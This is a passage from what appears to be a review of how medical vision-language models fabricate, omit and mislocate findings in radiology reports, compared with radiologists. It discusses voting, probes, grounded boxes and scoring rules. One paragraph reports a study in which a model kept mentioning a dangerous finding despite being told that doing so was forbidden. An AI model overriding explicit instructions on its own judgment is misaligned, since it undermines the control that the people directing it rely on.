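
Fabrications make up about half of the errors in Wang and Li's HalluCXR, while over-reading makes up only 1% of those in Kim and Mansfield's study. But Kim and Mansfield's sample of delayed diagnoses left out most false alarms, whereas Wang and Li included 153 normal X-rays and tried to count every unsupported finding.

Lotfinia and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because two radiologists answered the same 200 questions as the AI systems. The finding was present in 100 cases and absent in 100. The radiologists answered 86% and 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% to 73% for the systems. One radiologist missed 14 findings and reported 14 that were absent, while the other missed 10 and reported 26 that were absent. Commissions therefore made up 50% and 72% of their errors, at least as large a share as in HalluCXR.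 Garland's figures also imply a share far above 1%. Most, and perhaps all, of the gap in shares seems to come from how researchers collected the cases.

The four systems that used the image still differed from the two radiologists mainly in their rate of false alarms. They reported the finding in 40% to 49% of the cases without it, compared with 14% and 26% for the radiologists. They missed 5% to 27% of the real findings, a range that includes both radiologists' results (14% and 10%). One of the four was the image classifier, which has no language model, so its false alarms must have a cause other than habits of phrasing, such as a low decision threshold.

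The test probably produced more commissions than ordinary practice would. Half of the cases showed the finding, and the prevalence effect suggests that this makes radiologists more willing to report one. The labels marking findings as absent also came from reports, so some apparent false alarms may have been correct.

### Narrower questions, length flags and votes

Wang and Li tested three remedies that do not require retraining. The first was to ask a narrower question. When they asked a yes-or-no question about one finding instead of requesting a description of all findings, the share of answers with an error fell by an average of 55 percentage points across the five text-writing models. The reduction ranged from 18 points for Qwen2-VL to 75 for Gemini 3 Flash.

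Much of this improvement is illusory. An answer about one finding leaves less room for error, and the right answer to 79% of the questions was yes. A system that always said yes would have been wrong 21% of the time, almost exactly the error rate of Gemini 3 Flash (20.8%) and LLaVA-NeXT (20.9%). Their balanced accuracy was 52.7% and 50.0%, where 50% is chance. GPT-5.1 reached 74.2%, so narrower questions may help a model that can distinguish present findings from absent ones. The other two appeared to improve mostly because they tended to say yes, which produces a fabrication whenever the finding is absent.

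The second remedy is to flag long answers for review. Answers with errors averaged 1,297 characters, and those without averaged 402. A cut-off at 745 characters would catch 69% of the answers with errors and wrongly flag 11% of those without.

However, the requests that produced long answers also produced most errors. A better test is whether length predicts errors among answers to the same request. Wang and Li measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty answer is longer than a randomly chosen sound one. A value of 0.5 means that length does not help predict errors. The value was 0.78 overall and 0.79 for differential diagnoses, but 0.65 for descriptions of all findings and 0.45 for yes-or-no answers. Descriptions of all findings are the closest to a radiology report, and more than 80% of those by the text-writing models contained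 an error, so a radiologist would need to check the short ones too.

The third remedy is a vote, in which a finding counts only if enough of the six models report it. The fabrication rate was 0.329 when one model was enough and 0.054 when three had to agree. Weighting each model's vote by its past performance on that finding reduced the rate to 0.050, 84.8% below 0.329. But this comparison exaggerates the benefit of voting, because accepting every finding reported by any of the six models produces at least as many fabrications as relying on any one of them.

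Voting also works best when models make different mistakes. Wang and Li measured how often models' errors coincided, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). Pairs of models averaged 0.46, but Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT scored 0.82, so a vote by one added little to a vote by the other. Three models (BiomedCLIP, Gemini 3 Flash and InternVL2) did almost as well overall as all six, at half the cost. Stricter voting also removed real findings. The omission rate was 0.124 when one model was enough to report a finding and 0.530 when three had to agree.

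## Why do models leave out findings that are there?

Voting reduces fabrications but increases omissions, and models omit many findings even without a vote. One set of model-written reports that Corbière and colleagues scored contained only 20% of the critical and urgent findings in the reference reports.

In the running example, the draft leaves out a nodule in the right upper lung. The model may not have detected the nodule, or it may have detected it, meaning that its internal activations contained evidence of a nodule, but not mentioned it. Or the user may have asked only about the effusion. The draft would look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. A sharper image could help a model that did not detect the nodule, but not one that was following a narrow request.

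### Small findings and second findings

Models detect large abnormalities much more reliably than small ones. *ReVision3D* (2026) tested thirteen leading models on scans of 31 patients with liver lesions. No model found more than 7 of the 52 lesions smaller than 5 milliliters (13%), while ten found at least 55% of those larger than 100 milliliters. A round 5-milliliter lesion is about two centimeters across, so the missed lesions were not all tiny. However, the models received only eight evenly spaced slices of each scan, so some small lesions may have fallen between them. A radiologist who never scrolls to the slice with the nodule makes a similar search error.

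Small findings also disappear when an image loses detail. *Impact of Input Resolution in Mammographic Mass Detection* (2026) compared nine detection programs, which mark masses but do not write text, at several image sizes. On a mammogram with two small masses side by side, one program found both at 512 × 416 pixels and seven did at 1600 × 1280. Across the whole test, small masses were the hardest to find at every image size.

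Loss of detail may cause models to miss more findings than noise, which obscures faint ones. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which used only 21 CT scans, a program for finding lung nodules detected about 45% of 126 nodules under normal conditions. Its sensitivity fell by 19 percentage points when the slices were 5 millimeters thick, but by only 3 to 4 points when the researchers added noise to imitate a lower dose of radiation.

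Manning and colleagues tracked radiologists and found that they missed nodules about as conspicuous as the ones they reported. Sharper images might therefore help models more than they would help those radiologists.

Radiologists can miss a second abnormality after finding a first, an error called satisfaction of search. Models may make the same error. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 real cases that doctors had chosen because each contained a trap. On an X-ray showing a broken thighbone and a broken kneecap, only two systems identified both fractures, and another found the thighbone fracture but missed the kneecap. On a different X-ray, all seven missed a second fracture, in the hip.

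Sharma and colleagues conclude that "the first finding ends the search", but their test cannot establish this. They did not show the systems the same X-rays without the first fracture, and they chose fractures that are easy to miss. The systems might have missed the second fracture even if it had been the only one.

### Evidence in the model but not in the report

If a model leaves out a finding but correctly answers "yes" when asked about it directly, that is only weak evidence that it detected the finding. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used software to erase lesions from 219 images and fill the gaps with imitation tissue. Nine commercial vision-language models answered correctly on 83% to 89% of the original images. After the lesions were erased, the models still reported them on 41%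 to 62% of the images.

The models reported a finding on only 9% to 31% of images from a separate set without lesions, so many of their "yes" answers on the erased images seem to have depended on something left after the erasure, such as the surrounding tissue or traces of the lesion. Specialists checked 36 of the erased images and accepted 20 as free of the finding. The nine models still reported it on 43% of those 20, so incomplete erasure is not the whole explanation.

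Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images with and without erased lesions. When asked directly about a lesion, it was correct on 85% of the original images and reported only 10% of the erased lesions as present, so its answers usually did depend on the lesion. When given an open request, it reported the finding on 47% of 36 original images. This suggests that it left out some findings it could detect, although 36 images are too few to estimate how many.

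Researchers can also look for evidence in a model's activations. *SelfCue* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple classifier, called a probe, trained to recognize 18 abnormalities from the activations of a model that writes chest CT reports. The area under the ROC curve was 0.848 for the probe and 0.739 for the finished reports. The probe scored at least 0.839 at every layer of the language model the researchers checked, so the drop came when the model turned its activations into words. They found similar drops with a different image encoder and a different language model.

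Part of this drop is unavoidable because the probe gives each scan a graded score, whereas a report usually either mentions an abnormality or does not. In the standard ROC model with two normal distributions of equal width, converting a score with an area of 0.848 into the best possible yes-or-no decision lowers the area to about 0.77.

A fairer comparison uses F1, which requires a yes-or-no decision from both the probe and the report. F1 combines recall, the share of real abnormalities that a report mentions, with precision, the share of its mentions that are correct. The published figures imply an F1 of about 0.58 for the probe and 0.48 for the reports, each at its best cut-off. The model therefore seems to leave out some findings for which its activations contain evidence.

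SelfCue, the remedy that Liang and colleagues propose, lists the abnormalities that the probe has found and runs the model twice, once with the list in its instructions and once without. For each possible next word fragment, it then combines the two scores:

combined score = score with list + α × (score with list − score without list).

A larger α makes the list more influential. At α = 1, recall was 45%, compared with 37% when the model received the list without amplification. Precision hardly changed (58% compared with 59%). However, the method also amplifies the probe's mistakes. The reports mentioned 86% of the abnormalities that the probe had listed wrongly, up from 61%.

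Detection failures still seem to be the larger problem. When the researchers replaced the probe's list with the correct one, F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.87. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from the probe failing to recognize findings, not from the model failing to write down what was on the list.

The closest human counterpart to an unreported finding is a decision error. A high decision threshold could produce such errors in a model too. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 6,048 yes-or-no questions, half of which concerned findings that were present. One model, Qwen, answered "yes" to only 8.9%.

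But Qwen's accuracy was 51.8%, which implies that it answered "yes" to about 11% of the questions where the finding was present and 7% of those where it was absent. Because the model barely distinguishes present findings from absent ones, lowering its threshold for "yes" would mostly replace omissions with false alarms.

### Rare findings

The models in Wang and Li's HalluCXR omitted rare findings most often. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in four models that write chest CT reports. For the most common quarter of 18 abnormalities, the models mentioned 19% to 30% of cases, compared with 0% to 9% for the rarest quarter.

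Maye-Lasserre and colleagues attribute these omissions to "template collapse", in which a model repeats a few standard sentences about normal anatomy. Most abnormalities are absent from any given scan, so a model that learns to predict the next word can do well this way. They measured the repetition by calculating the effective number of different two-word phrases, 2^H, where H is the entropy of the phrases in bits. The number is high when a set of reports uses many phrases about equally often. It was 2,402 for the radiologists' reports and between 271 and 1,393 for the models'.

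Their own system, CLarGen, separates detection from writing. A classifier first checks the scan for the 18 abnormalities, with extra weight on rare ones during training. CLarGen then retrieves past reports with similar findings, and a language model writes the new report from these and the classifier's results. CLarGen mentioned 63% of the cases in the rarest quarter and 62% in the most common quarter. But its precision was only 41%, compared with 49% for the most precise of the other four models. CLarGen also used a different image encoder, so the separation may not explain the whole improvement.

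Retrieving past reports does not seem to be enough by itself to prevent omissions. In *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026), retrieval reduced the omission rate for chest X-rays only from 0.80 to 0.74, and 76% of the new reports gained an unsupported finding that the researchers could trace to a retrieved report.

These omissions resemble the prevalence effect in radiologists, who miss fewer cancers when more of the cases they read show cancer. But a model's bias toward common findings comes from its training data, so changing the mix of cases it is given would probably not help unless the developers retrained it. Giving rare abnormalities extra weight in training is similar to adding fake targets to breast-screening images, and could likewise cause more false alarms.

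### Learning from incomplete reports

Models also learn omissions from radiologists' reports. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists reread X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, and compared their findings with the original reports. The reports omitted 16 of 142 pleural effusions (11%), 21 of 55 cases of partial lung collapse (38%) and 14 of 32 enlarged hearts (44%). These rates may be too high, because a finding counted as present if either radiologist thought it at least probable.

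Many of these omissions may have been deliberate. If a doctor in intensive care orders an X-ray to check the position of a tube, the radiologist may not mention a slightly enlarged heart. But a model trained on the report learns the same thing whether the radiologist missed the enlargement or considered it unimportant.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the effect by deleting mentions of a finding from 10%, 20% or 30% of the training reports of patients who had it. The more mentions they deleted, the fewer real findings the model reported. They then corrected the training objective so that a missing mention counts as "unknown" instead of "absent":

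loss = αP⁺ + (U⁻ − αP⁻).

α is the estimated share of patients with the finding. P⁺ and P⁻ are average penalties measured on patients whose original reports mention the finding. P⁺ is the penalty for failing to prefer a report that mentions it, and P⁻ is the penalty for failing to prefer one that leaves it out. U⁻ is the same penalty as P⁻, but averaged over all patients. Subtracting αP⁻ from U⁻ removes the pressure to leave the finding out of reports for patients who have it.

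With this correction, the model still reported 76% to 77% of real findings even when 30% of the mentions were missing. The formula assumes that radiologists omit findings at random, which is often untrue. On real reports, the correction helped recover omitted findings overall, but not enlarged hearts, which radiologists did not omit at random.

Incomplete reports also hide a model's omissions from researchers who score it against those reports. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, therefore propose scoring models against the X-ray instead. They ask a VLM whether a finding is present and whether the chest is free of it, then calculate (p + 1 − a)/2, where p and a are the probabilities of "yes" to the two questions. If the VLM answers "yes" to everything, the score is near one half, which counts as uncertainty. But this method cannot reveal an omission if the VLM misses the finding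 too.

Models also leave out findings because their reports are limited in length. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) distinguishes exhaustive reports, which list every normal and abnormal finding, from minimal ones, which list only the abnormalities most likely to matter. *Clinical Reasoning Under a Partially Observed Objective* (2026) describes a system that adds statements to a report as long as they raise an automatic score. The score kept rising until the report had 53 statements, while reference reports averaged about nine. The gain per statement fell from 0.0070 for statements 12 to 15 to 0.0007 by statement 53, so the developers chose a much shorter report. Length limits probably affect rare findings most, because a statement that is true of few patients adds little to an average score.

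Leaving something out can also be useful. *Positive, Negative, or Unmentioned* (2026) describes a CT report generator that learns from examples of findings that the reference report does not mention. Without these examples in training, its reports grew from 221 to 233 words and contained 0.27 more false findings on average.

### When the request is about something else

A model can also omit a finding because the user asked about another one. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this with 64 short texts describing a scan. Each text combined one of eight descriptions of a lung nodule with one of eight dangerous findings, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. Four models received each text with each of three instructions: to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, to report only the nodule, or to report all clinically significant findings.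 Two language models judged whether each answer mentioned the dangerous finding.

Shin also tested the models on images. He placed a star or a faint disc on the lungs in 12 pictures of the chest, making 48 images, and asked the models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw. The table shows how often each model reported the dangerous finding in the texts and the star in the images.

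| Model | Detailed work-up of the nodule | Only the nodule | All significant findings | Star, while counting ribs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | about 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9% | 0% | about 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | about 100% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | about 100% | 50% |

When asked to describe everything, the models reported the star in 79% to 96% of images. Shin calls the difference in reporting between this open request and the narrow one the "inattentional gap". He calculates it only for cases where the model reported the finding under the open request, which excludes findings the model cannot report at all.

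Shin then gave 24 of the texts to three flagship models. GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding when the request was narrow, although only nine of its answers to the work-up request were usable. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96%, once calling it "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore". It still did so in 96% of cases when told that mentioning any other finding was forbidden and would count as failure. Shin suggests that developers weigh following instructions against reporting dangers differently, but his experiments did not test this.

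Answer length explains part of the gap. When the models were asked one question about the nodule, their answers averaged 189 characters and almost never included the dangerous finding. When they were asked three questions, their answers averaged 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the finding in 88% of cases, but the OpenAI models still never did.

Shin argues that the models' omissions resemble inattentional blindness even if the models were doing what they were told, because instructions also cause inattentional blindness in people. The radiologists who missed the gorilla had been looking for nodules. In another study he cites, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning when asked whether the patient had a melanoma. He adds that the better a model follows a badly chosen request, the more reliably it will leave out a danger.

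Shin's reply shows that the omissions are dangerous, but not that they have the same cause as human ones. The radiologists did not notice the gorilla and would presumably have mentioned it if they had. The models received a text that stated the dangerous finding, so their omissions are more like those of a consultant who reads the whole file but answers only the question asked. Omissions under the instruction to report only the nodule are the weakest evidence of a human-like failure, since an attentive person who obeyed it would also leave out the other finding. Omissions under the request for a detailed work-up are better evidence because that request does not forbid mentioning anything. Shin himself thinks the mechanism in models probably differs from the one in people.

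Because the texts stated the findings, this part of the study tested reporting and not perception. The image test did require perception, but it used stars and discs instead of diseases, and in the open request the models were asked for anything "unexpected or artificial", which practically told them to look for such objects. With that request, GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36% of the images that had none. Shin also tried real X-rays, and one model that mentioned an enlarged heart when asked openly left it out when counting ribs. But the judges disagreed too often for him to measure the effect.

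The exact rates are also uncertain because the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer and could have missed a warning at the end. When Shin repeated the work-up request three weeks later and had the judges read the full answers, the two OpenAI models mentioned the dangerous finding in 19% to 20% of cases, about twice the original rate but still far below the rate for the open request.

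### Second searches, checklists and double reading

Shin also tested a remedy similar to a second search. GPT-4o-mini wrote a report on the nodule in each of 24 texts and never mentioned the dangerous finding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked each report against its text for critical omissions and found all 24. On 24 similar texts without a dangerous finding, it raised three false alerts but never invented an acute disease.

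Claude Sonnet 4.6 had itself left out about half of the dangerous findings when asked for a work-up of the nodule, so the new instruction probably mattered more than the change of model. But in the second search, the model only had to find a sentence in a text. If a model cannot detect a small nodule in an image, asking it to look again with a broader instruction may not help.

Some systems already work like a checklist. CLarGen and SelfCue assess the same 18 abnormalities in every scan before they write, which prevents the model from overlooking any of those 18 but doesn't help with other findings. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) tested a more explicit version. Models filled in a checklist of 12 findings for a chest X-ray, and another model used the completed checklist to verify a sentence from a report.

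The measured benefit depended on which model read the checklist. When the researchers put the findings in a fixed order and marked every unmentioned one as absent, the benefit rose from 3.8% to 6.0% for the checking model used in training but fell from 7.0% to 3.1% for an independent one. Reasoning step by step about the sentence, without a checklist, appeared to work better. Like the checklist, training radiologists in systematic search had disappointing results.

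Programs that compare a finished report with the image are a counterpart to double reading. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes one that flags an omission when an abnormality has a visual evidence score of at least 0.6 but the report does not affirm it. Such a program cannot catch an omitted finding if its score is below the threshold.

A second reader is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Asking a second AI system, even one from a different company, will not reveal a fracture that both miss. In ClinEdge, pairs of systems both passed or both failed a case 74.4% of the time, compared with 66.8% if their failures had been independent, and all seven systems failed 11 of the 32 cases. Sharma and colleagues chose unusually hard cases, so errors may coincide less often in routine work.

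## Why do models put a real finding in the wrong place?

The draft in the running example also places the left pleural effusion on the right. Researchers use the term "localization error" for this and for two other errors. A model that marks its findings on the image may mark the wrong place, even if its text gives the right location. A model may also describe a finding correctly while relying on an unrelated part of the image. Each of these three errors can occur without the others, so each needs its own test. Kim and Mansfield's "location" errors differ from all three because they are missed findings.

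### Wrong sides and regions in the text

Location errors in a text can be large or small. For PET/CT scans, Nguyen and colleagues distinguish between placing an organ in the wrong part of the body (such as kidneys in the head and neck), assigning a lesion to the wrong organ, and confusing left with right or upper with lower within the correct organ.

In HalluCXR, Wang and Li define a spatial error as a wrong side or location, and rate its severity as 2 or 3 on a three-point scale. Such errors were rare overall, but their frequency varied greatly between models. Gemini, which judged the answers, found about 23 spatial errors per 100 answers from InternVL2, 17 from Qwen2-VL, 8 from LLaVA-NeXT, 2 from Gemini 3 Flash and 1 from BiomedCLIP. These figures are rough, partly because Gemini was judging a model from its own family. BiomedCLIP also only picks findings from a list that mentions no sides,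 so some of its 33 spatial errors are probably the judge's mistakes.

*Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found few such errors. In 40 chest X-ray reports by LLaVA-Med, experts counted three cases of "spatial or laterality confusion" and nine in which the location was too vague, such as "right lung" instead of "right lower lobe". Three kinds of further training each reduced the confusions to one but increased the vague locations to between 14 and 24. A report that names only the lung cannot get the lobe wrong, so the models may have made fewer errors without getting better at locating findings. The original model answered only 26.6% of questions involving sides or positions correctly, compared with 38.7% of all questions.

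Location errors may be more typical of models than of radiologists. In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023) had 16 radiologists correct chest X-ray reports written by a model and by other radiologists. Errors in the model's reports most often concerned the location or the finding itself, while those in the radiologists' reports most often concerned the severity or the finding. The model is now old, and newer ones differ widely.

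### Wrong sides in radiologists' reports

Radiologists confuse left and right too, sometimes with terrible results. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* mentions the removal of a patient's only functioning kidney and an amputation on the wrong side.

Health Imaging's *Radiologists infrequently misidentify body side of lesion* describes an audit of 1,065,322 reports from 2007 for wrong-side errors. The researchers searched reports with an addendum (a later correction or addition) for the words "left" and "right", looked for cases where the body of the report and its conclusion named different sides, and then checked the images to establish the correct side. *Process improvement for reducing side discrepancies in radiology reports* (2018) used a similar definition. Staff in a chest imaging department read all the reports from the last quarter of 2016 and tried to halve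 the number of contradictions with education and voice-recognition tools.

A radiologist who writes "left" in one section of a report and "right" in the next has usually seen where the lesion is, so the most likely cause is a slip in dictation. According to *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, the words that senior radiologists most often changed in residents' reports were "one", "none", "right" and "left", almost regardless of the specialty or type of scan. This also suggests slips, because errors from misreading the images would probably have varied more with the type of scan.

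However, if a radiologist mistakes the side and names it consistently, an audit that looks for contradictions is unlikely to find the error. The evidence that wrong-side errors are usually slips therefore applies mainly to errors that auditors can detect from the text.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify these errors. *Detecting Laterality Errors* treats them as interpretation errors, in which the radiologist sees the lesion but confuses its side. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* treats them as factual errors and groups them with typing mistakes and wrong units. The second classification fits a slip in dictation better, because the radiologist interpreted the image correctly.

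### Boxes in the wrong place

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, tested whether models can point to a target. They made 418 requests such as "Locate the liver", and each model replied with the coordinates of a box. The usual score for a box is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the model's box and the correct box share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. On three-dimensional scans, *RadSight* (2026) applies the same formula to volumes.

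For 56 requests that named a side, such as "left kidney", Chen and colleagues also counted how often the center of the model's box was in the wrong half of the image.

| Model | Boxes on the wrong side | Mean IoU, all requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 0.11 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 14% | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 0.20 |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 73% | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75% | 0.16 |

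A box of fixed size in the middle of every image would have scored 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored barely higher, although it rarely chose the wrong side, so a model can get the side right and still locate the target badly. Two medical models, Lingshu-7B and MedGemma-4B, scored lower than the fixed box, at 0.07 and 0.05.

Small targets were the hardest to locate. GPT-5.5's average score was 0.06 on the smallest quarter of targets and 0.44 on the largest. The models often drew a box around a whole organ when the target was a small lesion. The same error also lowers the score more for a small target, because a box that is one centimeter off misses a one-centimeter nodule completely but still covers most of a heart. Most targets were organs, so these results show how well models find anatomy and only indirectly how well they find disease.

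### Why models confuse left and right

One likely cause is that radiological images are mirrored. Radiologists view a chest X-ray as if facing the patient, so the patient's left is on the right of the image. A model that takes "left" to mean the left of the image will reverse every side. This would help explain why GPT-5.1 and GLM-4V-Plus chose the wrong side in about three-quarters of cases. Random guessing would be wrong only about half the time, which suggests a systematic reversal. GPT-5.5 never chose the wrong side, so newer models can overcome the problem.

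Models can also put a finding in the wrong place because they rely on what they learned about normal anatomy instead of the image. In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 and early 2025 about the relative positions of two organs on abdominal CT slices, for example whether the liver was to the right of the stomach. They flipped or rotated the slices at random and told the models to answer from the image. On left-right questions, GPT-4o's answers matched the image 50.6% of the time, no better than chance, but matched normal anatomy 75.7% of the time. When Wolf and colleagues put letters on the organs and asked about the letters without naming the organs, GPT-4o answered more than 85% of the questions correctly. It could judge positions, but the organs' names led it to rely on normal anatomy. Pixtral showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

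This is good evidence of habit in GPT-4o, but it does not apply directly to the misplaced effusion. The liver is on the right in nearly everyone, while an effusion can be on either side, so knowledge of anatomy would not lead a model to write "right pleural effusion". Frequent use of the phrase in the reports it was trained on might.

Kim and colleagues tried to train such habits away. They trained LLaVA-Med to prefer the correct one in pairs of answers that differed in one detail, such as "left" instead of "right", or in pairs of images with the abnormality on opposite sides. Accuracy on questions about sides and positions rose from 26.6% to about 36%, compared with 33% for the best existing method. The model still got most of these questions wrong, so it probably had problems besides a preference for certain words.

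A model may also lack precise information about position. The image encoder cuts an image into small patches and adds a signal to each one indicating its position. If this signal is weak, or fades before the language model uses it, the model may recognize fluid without locating it. The nearest evidence comes from Wolf and colleagues, who placed markers on blank white images and asked models which marker was above or to the left of the other. Janus Pro and especially Llama 3.2 did poorly even on this task. This shows a general difficulty with positions, but the researchers did not examine the position signal.

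The evidence is weakest for image flipping in training. Developers often flip images to get more training examples. If they flip a chest X-ray without swapping "left" and "right" in its report, they teach the model a false association. Wolf and colleagues flipped images only during testing, so their results do not show whether this happens. A model trained with half of its images flipped this way should choose sides roughly at random. None of the six models in the table has an error rate close to 50%, so flipping is unlikely to be the main explanation of their errors.

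### Correct statements that rest on the wrong area

A model can name the correct side without using the evidence there. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the areas that radiologists had marked, and the effect varied greatly by finding. Hiding a pleural effusion changed 25% of Qwen3-VL-32B's correct answers but 6% of Gemma-4-26B's. Hiding a lung opacity changed at most 4% of correct answers for every system that used the image.

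They also blacked out an equally large area elsewhere, usually the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. Hiding this comparison area changed 13.5% of Qwen3-VL-32B's correct answers, while hiding the marked area changed 17.5%, so the model relied on the marked area only slightly more. Gemma-4-26B and MedGemma-1.5-4B relied on the marked area more clearly, with differences of 18 to 20 percentage points. None of these models was more confident when its answer depended on the marked area, so a user could not have identified the well-supported answers by their confidence.

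The figure for effusions may be low because the researchers hid only one marked area at a time. When a patient had fluid on both sides, the other effusion stayed visible and "yes" was still correct.

Showing a model only the correct area does not help either. Chen and colleagues cropped images to the correct box before asking 589 questions about anatomy and abnormalities. On questions with short answers, such as yes or no, accuracy fell for all four models they tested. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 66.8%. They think the crop removed context that the models needed, including clues for telling left from right, but they did not test this explanation separately.

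### How grounded reporting works

In grounded reporting, a model must give an image region for each finding it reports. It can do this by treating coordinates as text. RadGrounder, described in *Scalable Training of Spatially Grounded 2D Vision-Language Models for Radiology* (2026), produces the corners of a box the same way it produces words.

*Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (Seibold, Jaus and colleagues, 2026) describes CheXTR, which is designed to identify the findings before it writes the report. It predicts a set of findings, each with a name, a severity, a degree of certainty and a location among 187 anatomical regions. A fixed template or a small language model then turns the set into sentences. The template takes the side, left or right, directly from the predicted region, so the side in the text always matches the region.

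CheXTR learns locations from the wording of radiologists' reports, and other software outlines the regions that the reports name. This means nobody has to draw boxes by hand, but errors in the reports carry over into the training data. When a report doesn't mention a side, the training target covers both sides, which could teach the model to mark both.

Seibold and colleagues compared six systems on two collections of chest X-rays in which radiologists had drawn boxes around findings. "Stated" is the share of these findings that the system's report named. "Hit" is the share of the named findings for which the system's region contained the center of the radiologist's box. The first row is a baseline that takes the correct list of findings and places each one at its usual location without using the image.

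| System | Stated, MS-CXR | Hit, MS-CXR | Stated, VinDr-CXR | Hit, VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual location | 100% | 94% | 100% | 65% |
| CheXTR | 80% | 100% | 39% | 96% |
| CheXOne | 66% | 94% | 32% | 79% |
| MAIRA-2 | 71% | 91% | 31% | 87% |
| RGRG | 75% | 89% | 26% | 77% |
| ChEX | 80% | 85% | 24% | 71% |
| CheXagent-2 | 67% | 76% | 28% | 80% |

On MS-CXR, the guess did about as well as the best systems, so a high hit rate there is weak evidence that a system used the image. On VinDr-CXR, all six systems beat the guess, but they named fewer than 40% of the findings, perhaps the easiest to locate, while the guess was scored on all of them. CheXTR's large regions also raise its hit rates, since a larger region is more likely to contain the center of a box. On a stricter measure that requires overlap, every system did poorly on VinDr-CXR.

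Whether a mark counts as misplaced depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the effusion in the running example fills a box six centimeters wide and four high, and the model draws a box of the same size two centimeters too high. The boxes share 12 square centimeters and together cover 36, so the IoU is 0.33. This fails the common threshold of 0.5, although a radiologist would find the fluid immediately. *EviGround-CT* (2026) uses a more lenient rule for CT reports, accepting an IoU of at least 0.10 or centers at most 30 millimeters apart. A box around the wrong lung would normally fail both rules. But lymph nodes on opposite sides of the windpipe can be less than 30 millimeters apart, so the lenient rule could accept a mark on the wrong side.

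The other two errors in the draft are harder to detect with grounded reporting. The draft leaves out the nodule, so there is no box to check. It also wrongly describes the heart as enlarged, but the box around the heart could still be perfectly placed.

A box is not evidence that a model can locate anything. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on answers alone, it stopped producing boxes. When they added examples with shuffled boxes, it produced a box for all 418 requests, but with a mean IoU of 0.02. With correct boxes in about 15% of the examples, the mean IoU rose to 0.36 on images it had not seen in training, and its answers were about as accurate as after training on answers alone.

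### What a box reveals about the misplaced effusion

The table shows four ways a grounded report could describe the left effusion. RadFact checks statements against a reference report. Its version for grounded reports measures whether a sentence is correct and whether its box is too, according to *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025). The last column applies the hit test of Seibold and colleagues.

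| Text | Region on the image | RadFact | Hit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right effusion | Around the fluid | Wrong sentence | Hit |
| Right effusion | On the healthy right side | Wrong sentence | Miss |
| Left effusion | On the healthy right side | Correct sentence, wrong box | Miss |
| Left effusion | Around the fluid, but the answer stays the same when the fluid is hidden | Correct sentence and box | Hit |

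The first case most resembles a radiologist's slip in dictation. The model boxed the fluid correctly but named the wrong side, perhaps because it mistook the right of the image for the patient's right. A radiologist who looks at the box can correct the word. The hit test misses this error because its categories name the disease but not the side. RadFact marks the sentence wrong and gives no credit for the correct box.

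In the second case, the radiologist follows the box to a healthy lung. They may conclude that the model invented the effusion and delete it, which would leave the real fluid unreported unless they also check the other side. A program that looks for contradictions in the text would miss the error, because the draft always places the effusion on the right. In the fourth case, both scores are perfect, and only a test like that of Lotfinia and colleagues would reveal the problem.

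A box can also help show whether a misplaced effusion is one error or two. A box around the fluid suggests the model detected it and made a single error of localization. A box on the healthy side could mean the model missed the real effusion and invented another, but this is less certain. If the model writes the coordinates after the words, it may have detected the fluid, written "right" by mistake and then placed the box to match.

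## Can a model's error be traced to seeing, recognising or deciding?

A box drawn on an image shows where a model places a finding, but not whether the model recognised the finding or used it to write the report. Radiologists' reports lack similar information, which Kundel and colleagues tried to obtain by tracking readers' eyes and sorting their misses into search, recognition and decision errors. Eye tracking can't be used on a model, so researchers have instead mapped the weight it gives to each part of an image, examined its internal activations, and changed the image or the question to see whether the answer changes.

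### Attention maps and eye movements

When a VLM produces the next word, each layer of its language model takes a weighted average of information from the earlier tokens, which include one for each patch of the image. The weights on the image tokens form an attention map, whose brightest areas have the largest weights.

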